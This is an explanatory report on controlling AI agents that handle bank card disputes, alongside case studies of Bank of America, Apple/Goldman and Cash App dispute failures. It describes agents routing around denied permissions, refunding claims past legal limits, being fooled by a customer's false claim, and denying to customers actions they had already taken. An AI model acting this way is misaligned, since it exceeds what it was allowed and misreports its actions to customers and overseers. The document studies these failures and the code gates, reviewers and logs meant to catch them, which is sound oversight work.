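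Withholding a tool from an agent doesn't help if another tool has the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, notes that agents look for other ways to proceed after someone denies them permission. One interviewee refused several requests and saw the agent continue another way. An agent that can't post a dispute credit might refund a "fee" of the same amount, so a limit on refunds has to cover every tool that can put money in an account.

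### Fixed code for dates and limits

In Huyut's tests, agents did worst on rules that require counting days, whichever harness they ran in. They correctly handled 67% to 71% of cases involving customers' 14-day right to withdraw from a loan agreement, and 60% to 88% of cases involving unauthorised payments.

Suppose a payment leaves a customer's account on 20 September 2025 and she reports it on 26 October 2026. The European limit of 13 months ran out on 20 October, so she is six days late. Huyut's manual requires the agent to block the card and escalate such a claim, but in 56 episodes an agent refunded a payment reported after the limit. A program that compares the two dates will always get this right if somebody has entered the correct dates and rule.

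Banks have thousands of rules, and coding each one by hand is slow. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to do most of this work. The system splits a written policy into clauses, and the model turns each clause into rules that block a particular tool while a condition holds or until it holds. The model does this five times, and the system keeps only the rules that most attempts produce and that pass a set of automatic checks. A small program, the "gate", then enforces the rules without using a language model. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the gate either lets the call through or returns an error that identifies the rule that blocked it.

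The checks matter because many of the model's rules could not work. Of 79 candidate rules for an airline's policy, 29 (37%) were defective, as were 7 of 53 (13%) for a retailer's. One retail rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else, but it also blocked the two look-ups that authenticate customers, so no conversation could get past it.

A rule can pass all these checks and still do the opposite of what the policy requires. One telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu, Kim and Choi found the error by running the rule on old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful cases. A bank can test a new rule on closed disputes in the same way before turning it on.

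With the gate in place, the share of account-changing actions that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline's starting figure is 36.8% under a more lenient reading of a rule about customer confirmation. The agent made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but it completed more of the airline tasks consistently, so the improvement did not come just from doing less work.

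The gate accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's own statements. A bank would have to be stricter about the customer's messages. They can establish that she agrees to cancel her card, but not that the bank has already approved her dispute, which is the false claim that fooled agents in τ-Banking.

A gate on tools also can't control what the agent says. In CXBench, agents often left out the notice telling the customer where to send her letter. The bank can make giving this notice an action that its code controls, either by sending the address automatically or by refusing to file the dispute until the log shows that someone has sent it.

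### BMO's Smart Dispute

Code can also decide which step comes next. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, describe a system that BMO, the Canadian bank mentioned earlier, is evaluating in an internal pilot. One of its tests, Smart Dispute, covers disputes over card transactions under the bank's own policy. (It is not the Pega product of the same name.)

A language model first helps convert the policy into a chart of 26 steps and 9 decision points, which people review and freeze. At each step of a case, the model receives only the relevant part of the policy, the tools for that step and the facts established so far. It returns a finding in a fixed format. A program checks the format, saves the facts and moves to a permitted next step. For example, the model might decide whether the customer's story describes a cancelled subscription, but it can't skip the step for requesting the cancellation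 email.

Luo and colleagues compared this with a single agent that had the whole policy and managed the case itself. Each set-up ran 50 cases three times.

| Model | Right outcome in all three runs, single agent | With STAGE | Model cost per case, single agent | With STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54% | 96% | $0.007 | $0.027 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 90% | $0.036 | $0.209 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 24% | 70% | $0.070 | $0.056 |

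Even 21 cents is small next to the roughly $10 a bank spends handling a dispute. The gain came both from showing the model less of the policy at each step and from not letting it choose the next step. Haiku's score fell from 90% to 16% when every step came with the full policy, and to 34% when the model chose the next step itself. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell less, from 96% to 64% and 84% respectively.

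The scores in the table measure only whether the case ended correctly without the agent attempting a forbidden action. The researchers also checked whether agents carried out every required operation in the right order. On the longest procedures, single agents reached the right outcome in 72% to 77% of runs but never completed the full procedure. With STAGE, agents completed it in 70% to 91% of runs. CXBench found the same gap between outcome and procedure, and here the harness closed most of it without a better model.

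BMO's staff built both the system and the test, which used simulated customers, and nobody outside the bank can repeat the test because the policy and cases are private. With 50 cases, a score of 96% is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 87% and 99%. Luo and colleagues also don't report how much work it took to write the chart or would take to keep it up to date, and that work may well cost more than running the model. If the chart contains a mistake, the program will enforce it in every case.

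### A draft for the customer to confirm

In CXBench's normal mode, the agent has no tool for filing a dispute, so only the code around it can file the draft that the customer approved. The code ties the approval to the draft's exact contents, so approval of a $60 dispute can't be used to file one for $90. The NOMOS gate also uses up each approval when the agent acts on it, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed filing.

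Yu and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can file disputes itself. With GPT-5.4 on the 120 CXBench tasks, the share of runs that passed on both outcome and procedure fell from 20.8% (25 runs) to 0.8% (one run). This appears to strongly support keeping the filing tool away from the agent.

Most of that gap came from the scoring. The grader applied a ban on agents filing anything themselves, even to runs in which filing was the agent's job, so almost every run failed automatically. When the researchers removed the checks related to filing and rescored the same conversations, 22 runs (18.3%) passed. The remaining difference of three runs in 120 could easily be chance, although the data can't rule out an effect of as much as ten percentage points.

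So there is no good evidence that a confirmed draft makes an agent more careful about the rest of the procedure. The agent can still omit a notice or promise the customer that she will win. The narrower case for the control, which doesn't depend on these scores, is that the bank files nothing the customer hasn't had a chance to see.

It helps if the customer can correct the draft as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can either confirm a proposed action or take back control and change its details. With this option, a customer who sees "$100 cash withdrawal, never received" could change it to "received $60 of $100".

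### A second copy of the model

Huyut's reviewer was the same model as the agent and had the same manual and conversation. With the reviewer, violations fell from 60 of 624 episodes (9.6%) to 40 (6.4%). Over-refusals stayed about the same, at 1.4% compared with 1.6%, although Huyut had predicted that the reviewer would also block legitimate requests. The models had to process about 1.8 times as much text, which is a small added expense for a bank given the drop in violations.

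The reviewer blocked at least one action in 88 episodes (14.1%), but violations fell by only 20. Many of the blocks presumably stopped something harmless that the agent then did another way. This went well here, but it may not elsewhere. Huyut cites a study by Tanveer in which a model checking its own kind of work in mathematics rejected 35% of correct answers.

A second copy of the model is a weak check on mistakes that come from the model itself. Adding one as a reviewer raised the share of correct decisions on unauthorised payments from 69% to 88%, but on the 14-day loan window it stayed at 67%, probably because both copies miscounted the days in the same way. A reviewer from a different developer might catch more mistakes, though Huyut didn't test one. A few lines of code check dates better than either reviewer and cost less.

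### When an employee adds judgement

Banks often expect escalation to staff to make up for weaknesses in their other controls. Employees may well reach a better decision if they can call the customer, read the merchant's documents and overrule the software, but their review mostly adds delay if they see only a recommendation and an "approve" button and have 200 more cases waiting.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, applies a similar test in *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment software. A person's involvement counts as meaningful only if they can influence the decision before it applies and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO often saw signs that hiring managers studied the candidates with high scores but rejected those with low scores after a glance, or without looking at all, which left the software to decide on the low scorers.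 A dispute team under pressure could easily do the same, reading the claims that the software recommends paying and accepting the refusals with little or no review, although the refusals need more care.

Even experts with enough time can defer to software. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were staged and wrong unusually often, so these figures are a poor guide to everyday practice, but they show that people can come to trust software after only ten correct suggestions. Another review,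 *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adds that people defer more when the software's answer is harder to check independently.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, cites several studies which found that judges often override software's recommendations. Studies of fraud analysts, whose work is closest to disputes, disagree on whether seeing a model's score makes decisions more accurate. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts who saw the score worked faster but less accurately than those who saw only the data. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) reported that the score saved analysts almost 30 seconds per decision and made them more accurate, because they rejected fewer legitimate payments. A bank can't assume either result, so it has to measure how the score affects its own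 staff.

Heavy workloads weaken review even where no software is involved. Courts in Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests a year to rule against people who haven't responded to a debt claim, and court lawyers spend about four minutes on each. These requests resemble refused disputes because the person who would lose is usually silent. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt buyer. In 4%, a serious defect should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10%, the court should have reduced the amount. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had turned down none, although six had serious defects.

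The same researchers then tested whether AI could help. They asked 66 law students to review such cases, half of them with an assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the passage it relied on. Students with the assistant were 6% more accurate and 26% faster. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. Unlike the court's staff, they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. For disputes, this supports showing the employee the delivery record itself, with the relevant line highlighted, and not just a summary saying that the parcel arrived.

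Reviewers can also become less careful as they get used to a system. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed computer code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the study did not measure its quality directly.

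Sending employees more cases to review can make a bank less safe if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) derives this result from a model of reviewers who tire. Suppose the 40 riskiest cases of the day contain eight wrong recommendations, and the next 160 contain four more. An employee who gets only the 40 reads them properly and catches 90% of the errors, which is about seven. If she gets all 200 and catches 40%, she finds about five. The percentages are invented, but any bank could estimate its own by mixing in closed cases whose recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many its staff catch.

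The best evidence on what employees add to an AI system's decisions comes from lending. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese company where an AI model recommends the terms of a loan and an officer interviews the applicant for about half an hour before deciding. On average, officers' changes to the recommendations increased profits. Officers added more when they had learned something the model didn't know, such as the reason for a lawsuit or whether family would help with repayments. They added less at peak hours, around holidays, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when the borrower came from their home town. The data covered only approved loans, so they can't show whether officers were right to refuse people.

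Showing staff the software's reasons can also help. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu with loan staff. Those who saw the model's main reasons didn't disagree with it much more often, but they chose better moments to do so, typically when the reasons contradicted each other. Overall, they wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

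A bank should escalate relatively few cases and give employees the time and means to find out more about each. A disputed gym subscription is worth escalating because a five-minute call may settle whether the customer cancelled, but a duplicate charge that two records already prove is not. Employees also have to be free to disagree with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding it should not harm an employee's career, which is difficult to ensure if the bank ranks its staff by cases closed per hour.

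Wherever possible, code rather than the agent should trigger escalation to an employee, for example when a customer asks for a person, fails an identity check twice or disputes an amount over the limit. The escalated case should show its legal deadline, since an employee who receives a claim on the ninth business day has only one day to investigate it or post the provisional credit.

### The action log

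Banks commonly check quality by reading a selection of conversations, but this can miss a lot. In Huyut's study, the agent denied to the customer an action it had just taken in 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation.

In the typical case, a customer asks to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day withdrawal period has ended. The agent miscounts the days and processes the withdrawal. When she asks for an exception, it replies that the period has expired and that it can't help. The conversation shows a polite and correct refusal, but her loan agreement has already been cancelled. These denials were most common in the pipeline, where the model writes its list of actions before its message. In several episodes, the model detected the date error halfway through the message, when the withdrawal was already on the list.

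The size of the effect is uncertain. Two language models identified the denials, and Huyut mostly agreed with them after checking a sample of 100 episodes by hand. If a denial counts whenever the model that flagged them more readily found one, the share is 41%. The customer's second message was scripted as though the agent had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials. A simple automatic check found the opposite fault, claiming an action that never happened, in only 0.1% of episodes.

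A useful log records each tool call, its result, when it happened, and whether the agent, the customer or the bank's own code started it. The program that runs the tools has to write the log, because a summary written by the agent would repeat the agent's mistakes. Nobody should be able to edit earlier entries.

The log can't replace the conversation either, because it may not show whether the agent gave a required notice. Reviewers need to compare the two. A program can help by flagging every case in which the agent said it couldn't do something that the log shows it did.

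### A switch for one type of case

A bank will eventually find that its software is handling some cases wrongly. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses bank lending as an example of a "human-in-command" arrangement. In this arrangement, a person decides when and how the bank uses the AI system and can pause it if systematic bias appears.

The bank needs a separate off switch for each type of case and each action, because a single switch for the whole system would also stop work that should continue. If software is refusing valid claims about cash machines, for example, the bank has to stop those refusals immediately, but it should keep freezing stolen cards. The simplest design removes the agent's permission to use one tool on one type of dispute, in code that the agent can't change.

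Automated decisions should be easier to stop than to restart. A team leader on the night shift should be able to halt automated refusals without asking anyone, since a needless halt takes up only some staff time. Restarting should require evidence that somebody has found and fixed the fault. The halt must also cover decisions that have not yet taken effect, such as a refusal letter in the overnight queue.

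When a bank switches off the software for one type of claim, employees have to take over those cases, as they do under a daily cap. If the bank receives 300 such claims a day and each takes an employee 15 minutes, it needs 75 more hours of work a day, or about 11 people. A bank without those people will hesitate to use the switch. It can instead let the software keep paying small claims of that type and stop it only from refusing claims, or post provisional credits to gain time.

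## Errors repeated across many customers

A correlated error is a single fault that produces the same wrong decision in many cases. If a programmer enters the wrong deadline in a rules engine, the software refuses every claim that arrives after that deadline, whereas an employee who misremembers the deadline affects only the claims she handles.

A bank can repeat the same error across many customers without having a high error rate. Suppose banks A and B each wrongly refuse an average of 4,000 claims a year. At A, each wrong refusal has a separate cause, so the yearly total lies between about 3,870 and 4,130 in 19 years out of 20. B makes no wrong refusals in nine years out of ten, but in the other year one faulty rule causes 40,000. Over time, a customer has the same chance of a wrong refusal at either bank. But B can pass every test for years before the faulty rule takes effect, and the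 customers affected will probably resemble each other, because the same rule applied to them all.

### 800,000 disputes a year

Suppose a bank automates 800,000 disputes a year, or about 2,190 a day. If the software wrongly refuses 0.5% of them for reasons unrelated to one another, it harms 4,000 people a year. If a rule change then makes it wrongly refuse another 2%, it harms about 44 more people a day, or about 2,600 if the bank takes 60 days to find the fault.

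After 60 days, the faulty rule has harmed about four times as many people as the scattered errors did in the same period, but fewer than those errors harm in a year. By day 92, it has harmed more people than they do in a full year. The total depends on how many cases the fault affects and how long it lasts, and the bank has more control over the duration.

| Days until the bank finds the fault | Customers harmed, fault in 2% of cases | Customers harmed, fault in 0.1% of cases |
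|---|---|---|
| 3 | 130 | 7 |
| 60 | 2,600 | 130 |
| 253 | 11,100 | 550 |
| 365 | 16,000 | 800 |

The 253 days in the third row are how long Bank of America used the fraud filter described below.

### What a daily sample catches

Suppose a faulty rule affects 2% of disputes, and employees review 50 randomly chosen disputes a day. The chance that they see at least one affected dispute on a given day is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Over three days, the chance rises to about 95%.

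Faults that affect fewer cases take much longer to find. If a fault affects 0.1% of cases, the bank has to review about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 60 days at 50 cases a day.

Sampling a bad case helps only if the reviewer recognises the error. If she recognises one in five of the bad cases she sees, the daily chance of catching the 2% fault falls from 64% to 18%. If she learned the rules from the same mistaken manual as the programmer, she will never catch the error. For example, a reviewer trained at one of the banks that misapply the 60-day notice deadline would approve every wrong refusal caused by that mistake.

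She may also recognise the error but miss the pattern. Scattered errors affect 0.5% of cases, so 22% of daily samples contain at least one, and a single bad case looks like an ordinary slip. After a week she has read 350 cases and can expect about two scattered errors and seven caused by the rule. If she has recorded the cause of each, the seven identical entries are hard to overlook.

The bank can find wrongful refusals sooner by sampling only refused disputes. If the software normally refuses 10% of disputes, a fault that makes it wrongly refuse another 0.1% of all disputes accounts for about 1% of refusals. Reviewing 300 refusals then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors, and takes six days instead of 60 at the same rate of review.

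Counting refusals takes even less work. The 2% fault raises them from about 219 a day to 263, and chance alone rarely moves the daily figure by more than 30, so the change could show up on the first day. The 0.1% fault adds only two refusals a day and would take about a year to stand out. A wave of false claims would also raise the count, so somebody still has to read some cases.

It is better to find the fault before it affects any customer. If the bank runs the new rule on last month's 66,000 closed disputes, about 1,300 decisions will change, and an employee can read 50 of those in a day or two. The bank can also apply the new rule to only 5% of disputes at first and take its daily sample from those. It would still have a 95% chance of detecting the 2% fault within three days, but the rule would have harmed about seven customers by then instead of 130.

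### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 American states onto prepaid debit cards. In the summer of 2020, reports of stolen benefits surged. Until then, according to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* (2022), staff investigating such claims could compare the place of a withdrawal with the customer's home, look at camera footage from the cash machine, or contact the customer.

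On 28 September 2020 the bank began running these claims through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank refused it without further investigation and usually froze the account. Customers with frozen accounts could not access their existing benefits or receive new ones.

According to the US District Court for the Southern District of California in *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation* (2025), one indicator applied to claims about PIN transactions, so the bank automatically refused any claim about a cash machine withdrawal. The customer received a form letter saying she could ask for the documents, "if any", that the bank had relied on.

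The bank refused about 188,000 claims this way, or roughly 740 a day, from more than 100,000 cardholders. It also ran the filter on old claims. In California it reversed more than 11,000 refunds it had already paid after investigating the claims.

The software mostly worked as the bank intended. In an internal presentation from September 2020, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would refuse some valid claims. Checking a daily sample of refusals against the bank's policy wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the refusals followed that policy.

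Customers also had no working way to reach a person. In California, the bank generally told customers with frozen accounts to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. The bank hadn't told the department about the filter beforehand. Until 18 March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for customers whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

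An injunction in *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) barred the bank from considering the filter's results when deciding these claims, and the bank stopped using the filter on 8 June 2021. The CFPB later fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC, which regulates national banks, fined it another $125 million (OCC, 2022). The fines total about $1,200 per refused claim. The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings.

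The bank argues that it faced an extraordinary crime wave, which is true. California's auditor estimated about $10.4 billion in fraudulent benefit claims as of January 2021. The bank also argues that it has since fully compensated the customers who are suing it, according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*. But a rule that refuses every cash machine claim refuses victims of theft as well as fraudsters. If 70% of those claims were false, the rule would decide 70% of them correctly but still wrongly refuse every honest customer.

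Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reports that in August Judge Gonzalo Curiel sent the claims of more than 100,000 Californians against Bank of America to trial, including claims for triple and punitive damages. According to Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), a notice from the customers' lawyers, the trial will have to decide whether the bank acted with "malice or oppression". Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026) reports that a similar suit with 123 named plaintiffs is going ahead in Nevada.

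### Apple Card disputes that never arrived

Goldman Sachs issued the Apple Card and agreed to investigate disputes, while Apple designed the app through which customers reported them. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2024) describes a change that Apple made on 25 June 2020. After this change, the app sometimes responded to a customer's complaint with a link to a second form and a message that "we'll need a little more information". If the customer didn't complete the form, Apple never passed the dispute to Goldman, and neither company investigated.

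Tens of thousands of disputes were missing from Goldman's system, and the problem continued until at least the end of July 2021. Customers could reasonably think they had complained, because under the card's terms they had. Goldman could have reviewed every case in its system without finding the fault. A bank can find missing disputes only by comparing the number customers send with the number of cases it opens, and it needs its supplier's records to do so.

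The CFPB's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024) reports that on 16 August 2019 Goldman's board heard that the disputes system was "not fully ready" because of technological issues. Apple Card launched four days later. Under Goldman's contract with Apple, Apple could seek $25 million for every 90 days of delay that Goldman caused.

From then until at least December 2021, Goldman sent about 157,000 acknowledgments and 145,000 final letters late or not at all. It also held customers liable in tens of thousands of claims of unauthorised use without a reasonable investigation. Hundreds of customers got a bad mark on their credit reports over amounts they were still disputing. The CFPB blamed technology, procedures and staff together, so it isn't possible to tell from these numbers how much of the harm the software alone caused.

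The CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024) lists a $45 million penalty for Goldman and $25 million for Apple. An Apple spokesperson told Banking Dive that the problems were inadvertent, that Apple had worked with Goldman to fix them quickly, and that it strongly disagreed with the CFPB's account. Under new leadership, the CFPB ended the order against Apple after 11 months (CFPB, 2025).

### Cash App's templates

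Cash App, a payment app run by the American company Block, also offers a prepaid card. Block isn't a bank, but Regulation E applies to it. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Block, Inc* (2025) describes how Block answered customers with template messages it called "macros".

Block used one template to ask customers for details that the law doesn't require, such as whether they had contacted the merchant. If a customer didn't answer, Block left the investigation unfinished or never began it. It used another template to tell customers that it could do nothing more, and closed their cases. It sent a third in bulk to people with old cases, asking whether they still had a problem, although nobody had tried to solve it. This cleared the queue and would have improved any statistic that counted answered messages.

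Block also sometimes refused claims by treating a payment as authorised solely because it came from a "known device" or because the customer had paid the same person before. The CFPB describes criminals who posed as Cash App's support staff and persuaded customers to install remote-access software. Payments stolen that way could well come from the customer's own phone, so the known-device rule would work worst for these victims.

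Block counted the 60 days for reporting an error from the payment instead of the statement. This mistake is easy to write into a program, and it affects every customer who reports near the deadline. Block also failed to give provisional credit on at least 153,866 card claims that took longer than ten business days.

Some customers went to their own banks, which filed chargebacks against Block. From 2019 to at least 2023, Block challenged at least 75% of the chargebacks on payments between individuals, without checking whether the payments were authorised. If the bank persisted, Block nearly always gave in. But persisting takes time and money, and between 2019 and 2022 Block avoided paying 25% to 36% of the chargebacks.

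The CFPB's *Block, Inc* (2025) gives the penalty as $55 million, in addition to at least $75 million in redress.

### Old-fashioned faults

| Failure | What was at fault | How long it lasted | Would a review of closed cases have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America's filter | A fixed rule that the bank chose | Eight months | Only if the reviewer could question the rule |
| Apple's second form | The design of the app | At least 13 months | No, because nobody had opened a case |
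| Goldman's letters and investigations | Technology, procedures and staff | More than two years | Yes |
| Cash App's templates and refusals | Automatic messages and company policy | Several years | Yes, if the reviewer read the customer's messages |

None of these failures came from a language model, so they are not evidence that AI agents refuse valid claims. The parts that regulators describe in detail are fixed rules, forms and templates. A model that read customers' descriptions of thefts might have done better than Bank of America's filter, which ignored those descriptions.

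They are still useful evidence about deployment, because a bank that gives all its customers the same agent and instructions can repeat one mistake just as widely. Huyut's agents, for instance, often misjudged the 14-day loan window even when a second copy of the model checked them.

A fault in an agent can also be harder to identify than a fault in a rule. If someone adds an instruction to be sceptical of cash machine claims where the PIN was correct, the agent might refuse 60% of the valid ones instead of all of them. That would harm fewer people than Bank of America's rule, but an employee investigating one complaint could find similar claims that succeeded and conclude that nothing is wrong.

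An agent's behaviour can also change in many small ways when a developer replaces the underlying model, even if nobody at the bank has edited a rule. The bank should therefore test a new version of the model as carefully as a new rule.

### Wrong payments and wrong refusals

Mass errors in the customers' favour differ from mass errors against them mainly in who finds out.

| | Wrong payment | Wrong refusal |
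|---|---|---|
| Who notices | The bank's finance staff, or a merchant who receives a chargeback | The customer, unless she believes the letter |
| Who complains | The merchant, if there is a chargeback | Some of the customers |
| Who bears the loss | The bank or the merchant | The customer |
| Effect on the bank's figures | Losses rise | Losses fall |

Wrong refusals improve the figures that managers watch. A bank that introduces a faulty filter may see lower fraud losses and faster decisions in the same month, and conclude that the filter is working well.

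Bank of America made both kinds of mistake with the same filter. From 4 October to 2 December 2020, it failed to freeze accounts that the filter had flagged, so those customers kept access to their money. The bank discovered the error itself and froze most of the accounts around 17 December. But more than a year after it took back the 11,000 refunds, it was still correcting that error only for customers who asked. This is only one case, but it is consistent with a bank's incentive to fix errors faster when they expose it to losses than when they harm customers.

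Complaints are a poor way to detect wrong refusals. In the example above, the 2% rule wrongly refuses 44 people a day. If one refused customer in ten complains, the bank gets four complaints a day from this group and about 22 from the other people it refuses, some of whom were also wrongly refused. An increase from 22 to 26 looks like an ordinary busy day. If the bank sorts complaints by the reason for refusal, four a day about one rule should stand out within a week.

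Complaints can reveal these errors only if customers can get through. Bank of America accepted these disputes only by phone, and from September to December 2020 callers waited more than an hour on average to reach the team that handled them. When waits are that long, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the software works.

### The customers who lose most

An error that affects 2% of all cases can affect every case from one group of customers. Suppose an agent at an American bank reads "3/4" as 4 March, but some customers grew up writing the day first and mean 3 April. The agent might then refuse their claims as too late. The bank would report that the new version handles 98% of disputes correctly, which would be true, but customers who always write dates this way could have claims wrongly refused again and again.

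Random sampling is slow to find a fault that affects only a small group of customers. Sampling the group itself finds it almost at once, because if the software wrongly refuses everyone in the group, the first case a competent reviewer reads will show the error. As well as its general sample, the bank should review a few cases a week from each language, type of card, age band and method of contact. It won't think of every group in advance. For example, it is unlikely to list customers who write the day before the month in dates.

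The same refusal also harms some customers more than others. Bank of America's filter affected people who had lost their jobs and were living on the money in the frozen accounts. Some went months without it. Among the consequences, the CFPB lists late fees, missed phone and utility bills, and in some cases eviction, foreclosure and the loss of a car.

The customers who faced this harsher rule may also have been more likely than most to have a valid claim, because their cards initially had only a magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy more easily than a chip. American Banker notes that the bank had been putting chips in its ordinary debit cards since 2014, but the bank says its contract with the state didn't require them. The exceptions for people who reached a politician or a journalist probably favoured the people best at complaining rather than those who most needed the money.

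### Shared suppliers

Banks that buy the same software can make the same mistake at the same time. For example, an incorrect time limit in ServiceNow's rules pack for Visa disputes would affect every bank that installed the pack without checking it.

India's automatic limits on UPI chargebacks, described earlier, worked as designed but stalled legitimate disputes across the country because every participating bank used the same central system. Bank of America's filter also affected the benefit programmes of all 12 states that had hired the bank.

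Banks can share a supplier without realising it. Anthropic, for example, supplies both bunq and Gradient Labs. Two banks could pick different agent companies and still depend on the same model developer. The software around the model would differ, so the banks wouldn't repeat every mistake, but a weakness in the model could appear at both. If the model became unavailable, both would need extra employees at the same time.

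Sharing a supplier also has advantages. If ten banks use the same agent and each reviews 50 cases a day, together they review 3,000 cases in six days, which gives them a 95% chance of seeing the 0.1% fault. One bank alone would need 60 days. Once the fault is found, the supplier can correct it for all ten banks at once.

Banks that share a supplier get this benefit only if somebody combines their results. A bank may not want the supplier to tell competitors about its mistakes, and a supplier may not want to tell all its customers about a fault that only one of them has noticed. Contracts can deal with both problems by requiring the supplier to report every confirmed fault to all its customers, without naming the bank that found it. The supplier can also update one bank at a time, so that a bad version doesn't reach them all at once.

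### Are software errors easier to correct?

Supporters of automation reasonably reply that software makes the same mistake consistently and keeps records, so once a bank finds a fault, it can identify all the affected customers and repay them together. Employees' mistakes are scattered, and the bank may never find them.

Errors that share one cause can be much easier to find than scattered ones. The 800,000 disputes in the example include 80,000 refusals. If employees had made 4,000 of those refusals in error, each for a different reason, the bank would have to reread all 80,000 to find them. At 15 minutes each, that would take 20,000 hours, and no bank would do it. But an analyst can find the 2,600 customers harmed by a faulty rule by searching the database for every refusal that cites it.

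The reply can make software look safer than employees. If one in ten of the customers harmed by employees' errors complains and gets her money back, 3,600 are never repaid. If the bank finds the software's faulty rule after 60 days and repays 95% of the customers it harmed, only about 130 are never repaid. A customer might reasonably prefer the software if she could wait for the money.

The argument depends on the bank discovering the fault and wanting to correct it. Bank of America could presumably have used its records to identify every claim that its filter refused, but it kept refusing them until a court intervened.

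Not every company that uses software keeps good records. The CFPB was able to count 153,866 claims without provisional credit from Block's data, but it also found that Block had failed to keep evidence of its compliance for the required two years. A bank that uses a language-model agent must also save the action log, the conversation, the agent's instructions and the model version. It may not be able to reproduce a decision by rerunning the case, because the same model may answer differently or its developer may have withdrawn it.

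Employees can also repeat an error across many customers. Staff who follow the same bad manual make the same mistake, and both Goldman's failures and Block's involved staff or company policy. But employees follow instructions less strictly than software does, which is sometimes a fault and sometimes a safeguard. An employee who has refused 40 cash machine claims in one morning may ask her manager whether all of those customers could be lying.

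The reply is therefore strongest for small, well-documented claims from customers who can manage without the money while they wait. It is weak for people like those in the Bank of America case, because a refund two years later doesn't reverse an eviction.

### Finding and repaying the victims

A bank that discovers a faulty rule should first stop it from refusing more claims and save the exact version that was running. It then has to establish when the fault began, which is often months before anyone noticed it and may be earlier than the last software update.

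Next, the bank can run the corrected rule on every dispute closed in that period and list the decisions that change. The list will miss people like the Apple Card customers, whose complaints never became cases. To find them, the bank has to search chats, unfinished forms and call records for anyone who reported a problem but has no claim on file.

The bank must then decide whether to pay everyone on the list or investigate each claim. The reasoning is the same as for a write-off limit. Suppose the faulty rule refused 2,630 claims, 90% of them valid, and each investigation costs $25. If each claim is for $60, paying everyone costs about $158,000, while investigating and paying only the valid claims costs about $208,000. If each claim is for $900, paying everyone costs about $2.37 million, while investigating and paying only the valid claims costs about $2.20 million. Investigating the larger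 claims would therefore save money, but those customers have waited longest for the most money, so the bank could pay them provisionally while it investigates.

Regulators have required different methods of compensation in different cases. The CFPB's order requires Bank of America to pay affected customers the amounts they had claimed, plus a lump sum for the harm caused by the frozen or blocked account. Anyone who lost more can send evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022) puts the total harm at hundreds of millions of dollars. The lump sum is a sensible compromise, because few people keep records of losses such as those from an eviction, and waiting for individual evidence would delay payment to everyone.

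Goldman had to set aside at least $19.8 million. It had to pay some customers the disputed amount automatically, including those to whom it had sent a required letter late or not at all. Many customers whose disputes it had refused before 22 September 2021 got only a notice that the decision might have been wrong, and had 120 days to ask for a new investigation. Block had to pay between $75 million and $120 million to several groups, including customers whose accounts it had frozen for at least 14 days. The CFPB announced that these groups didn't need to do anything to receive the money.

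Requiring customers to answer a notice is cheaper and avoids paying false claims, but it misses many of the people it is meant to help. Suppose a bank writes to 1,000 customers, 500 of whom had valid claims, and 30% reply. If customers with valid claims are as likely to reply as the rest, 350 of them get nothing. The bank could reduce that number by reinvestigating the largest claims without waiting for a reply.

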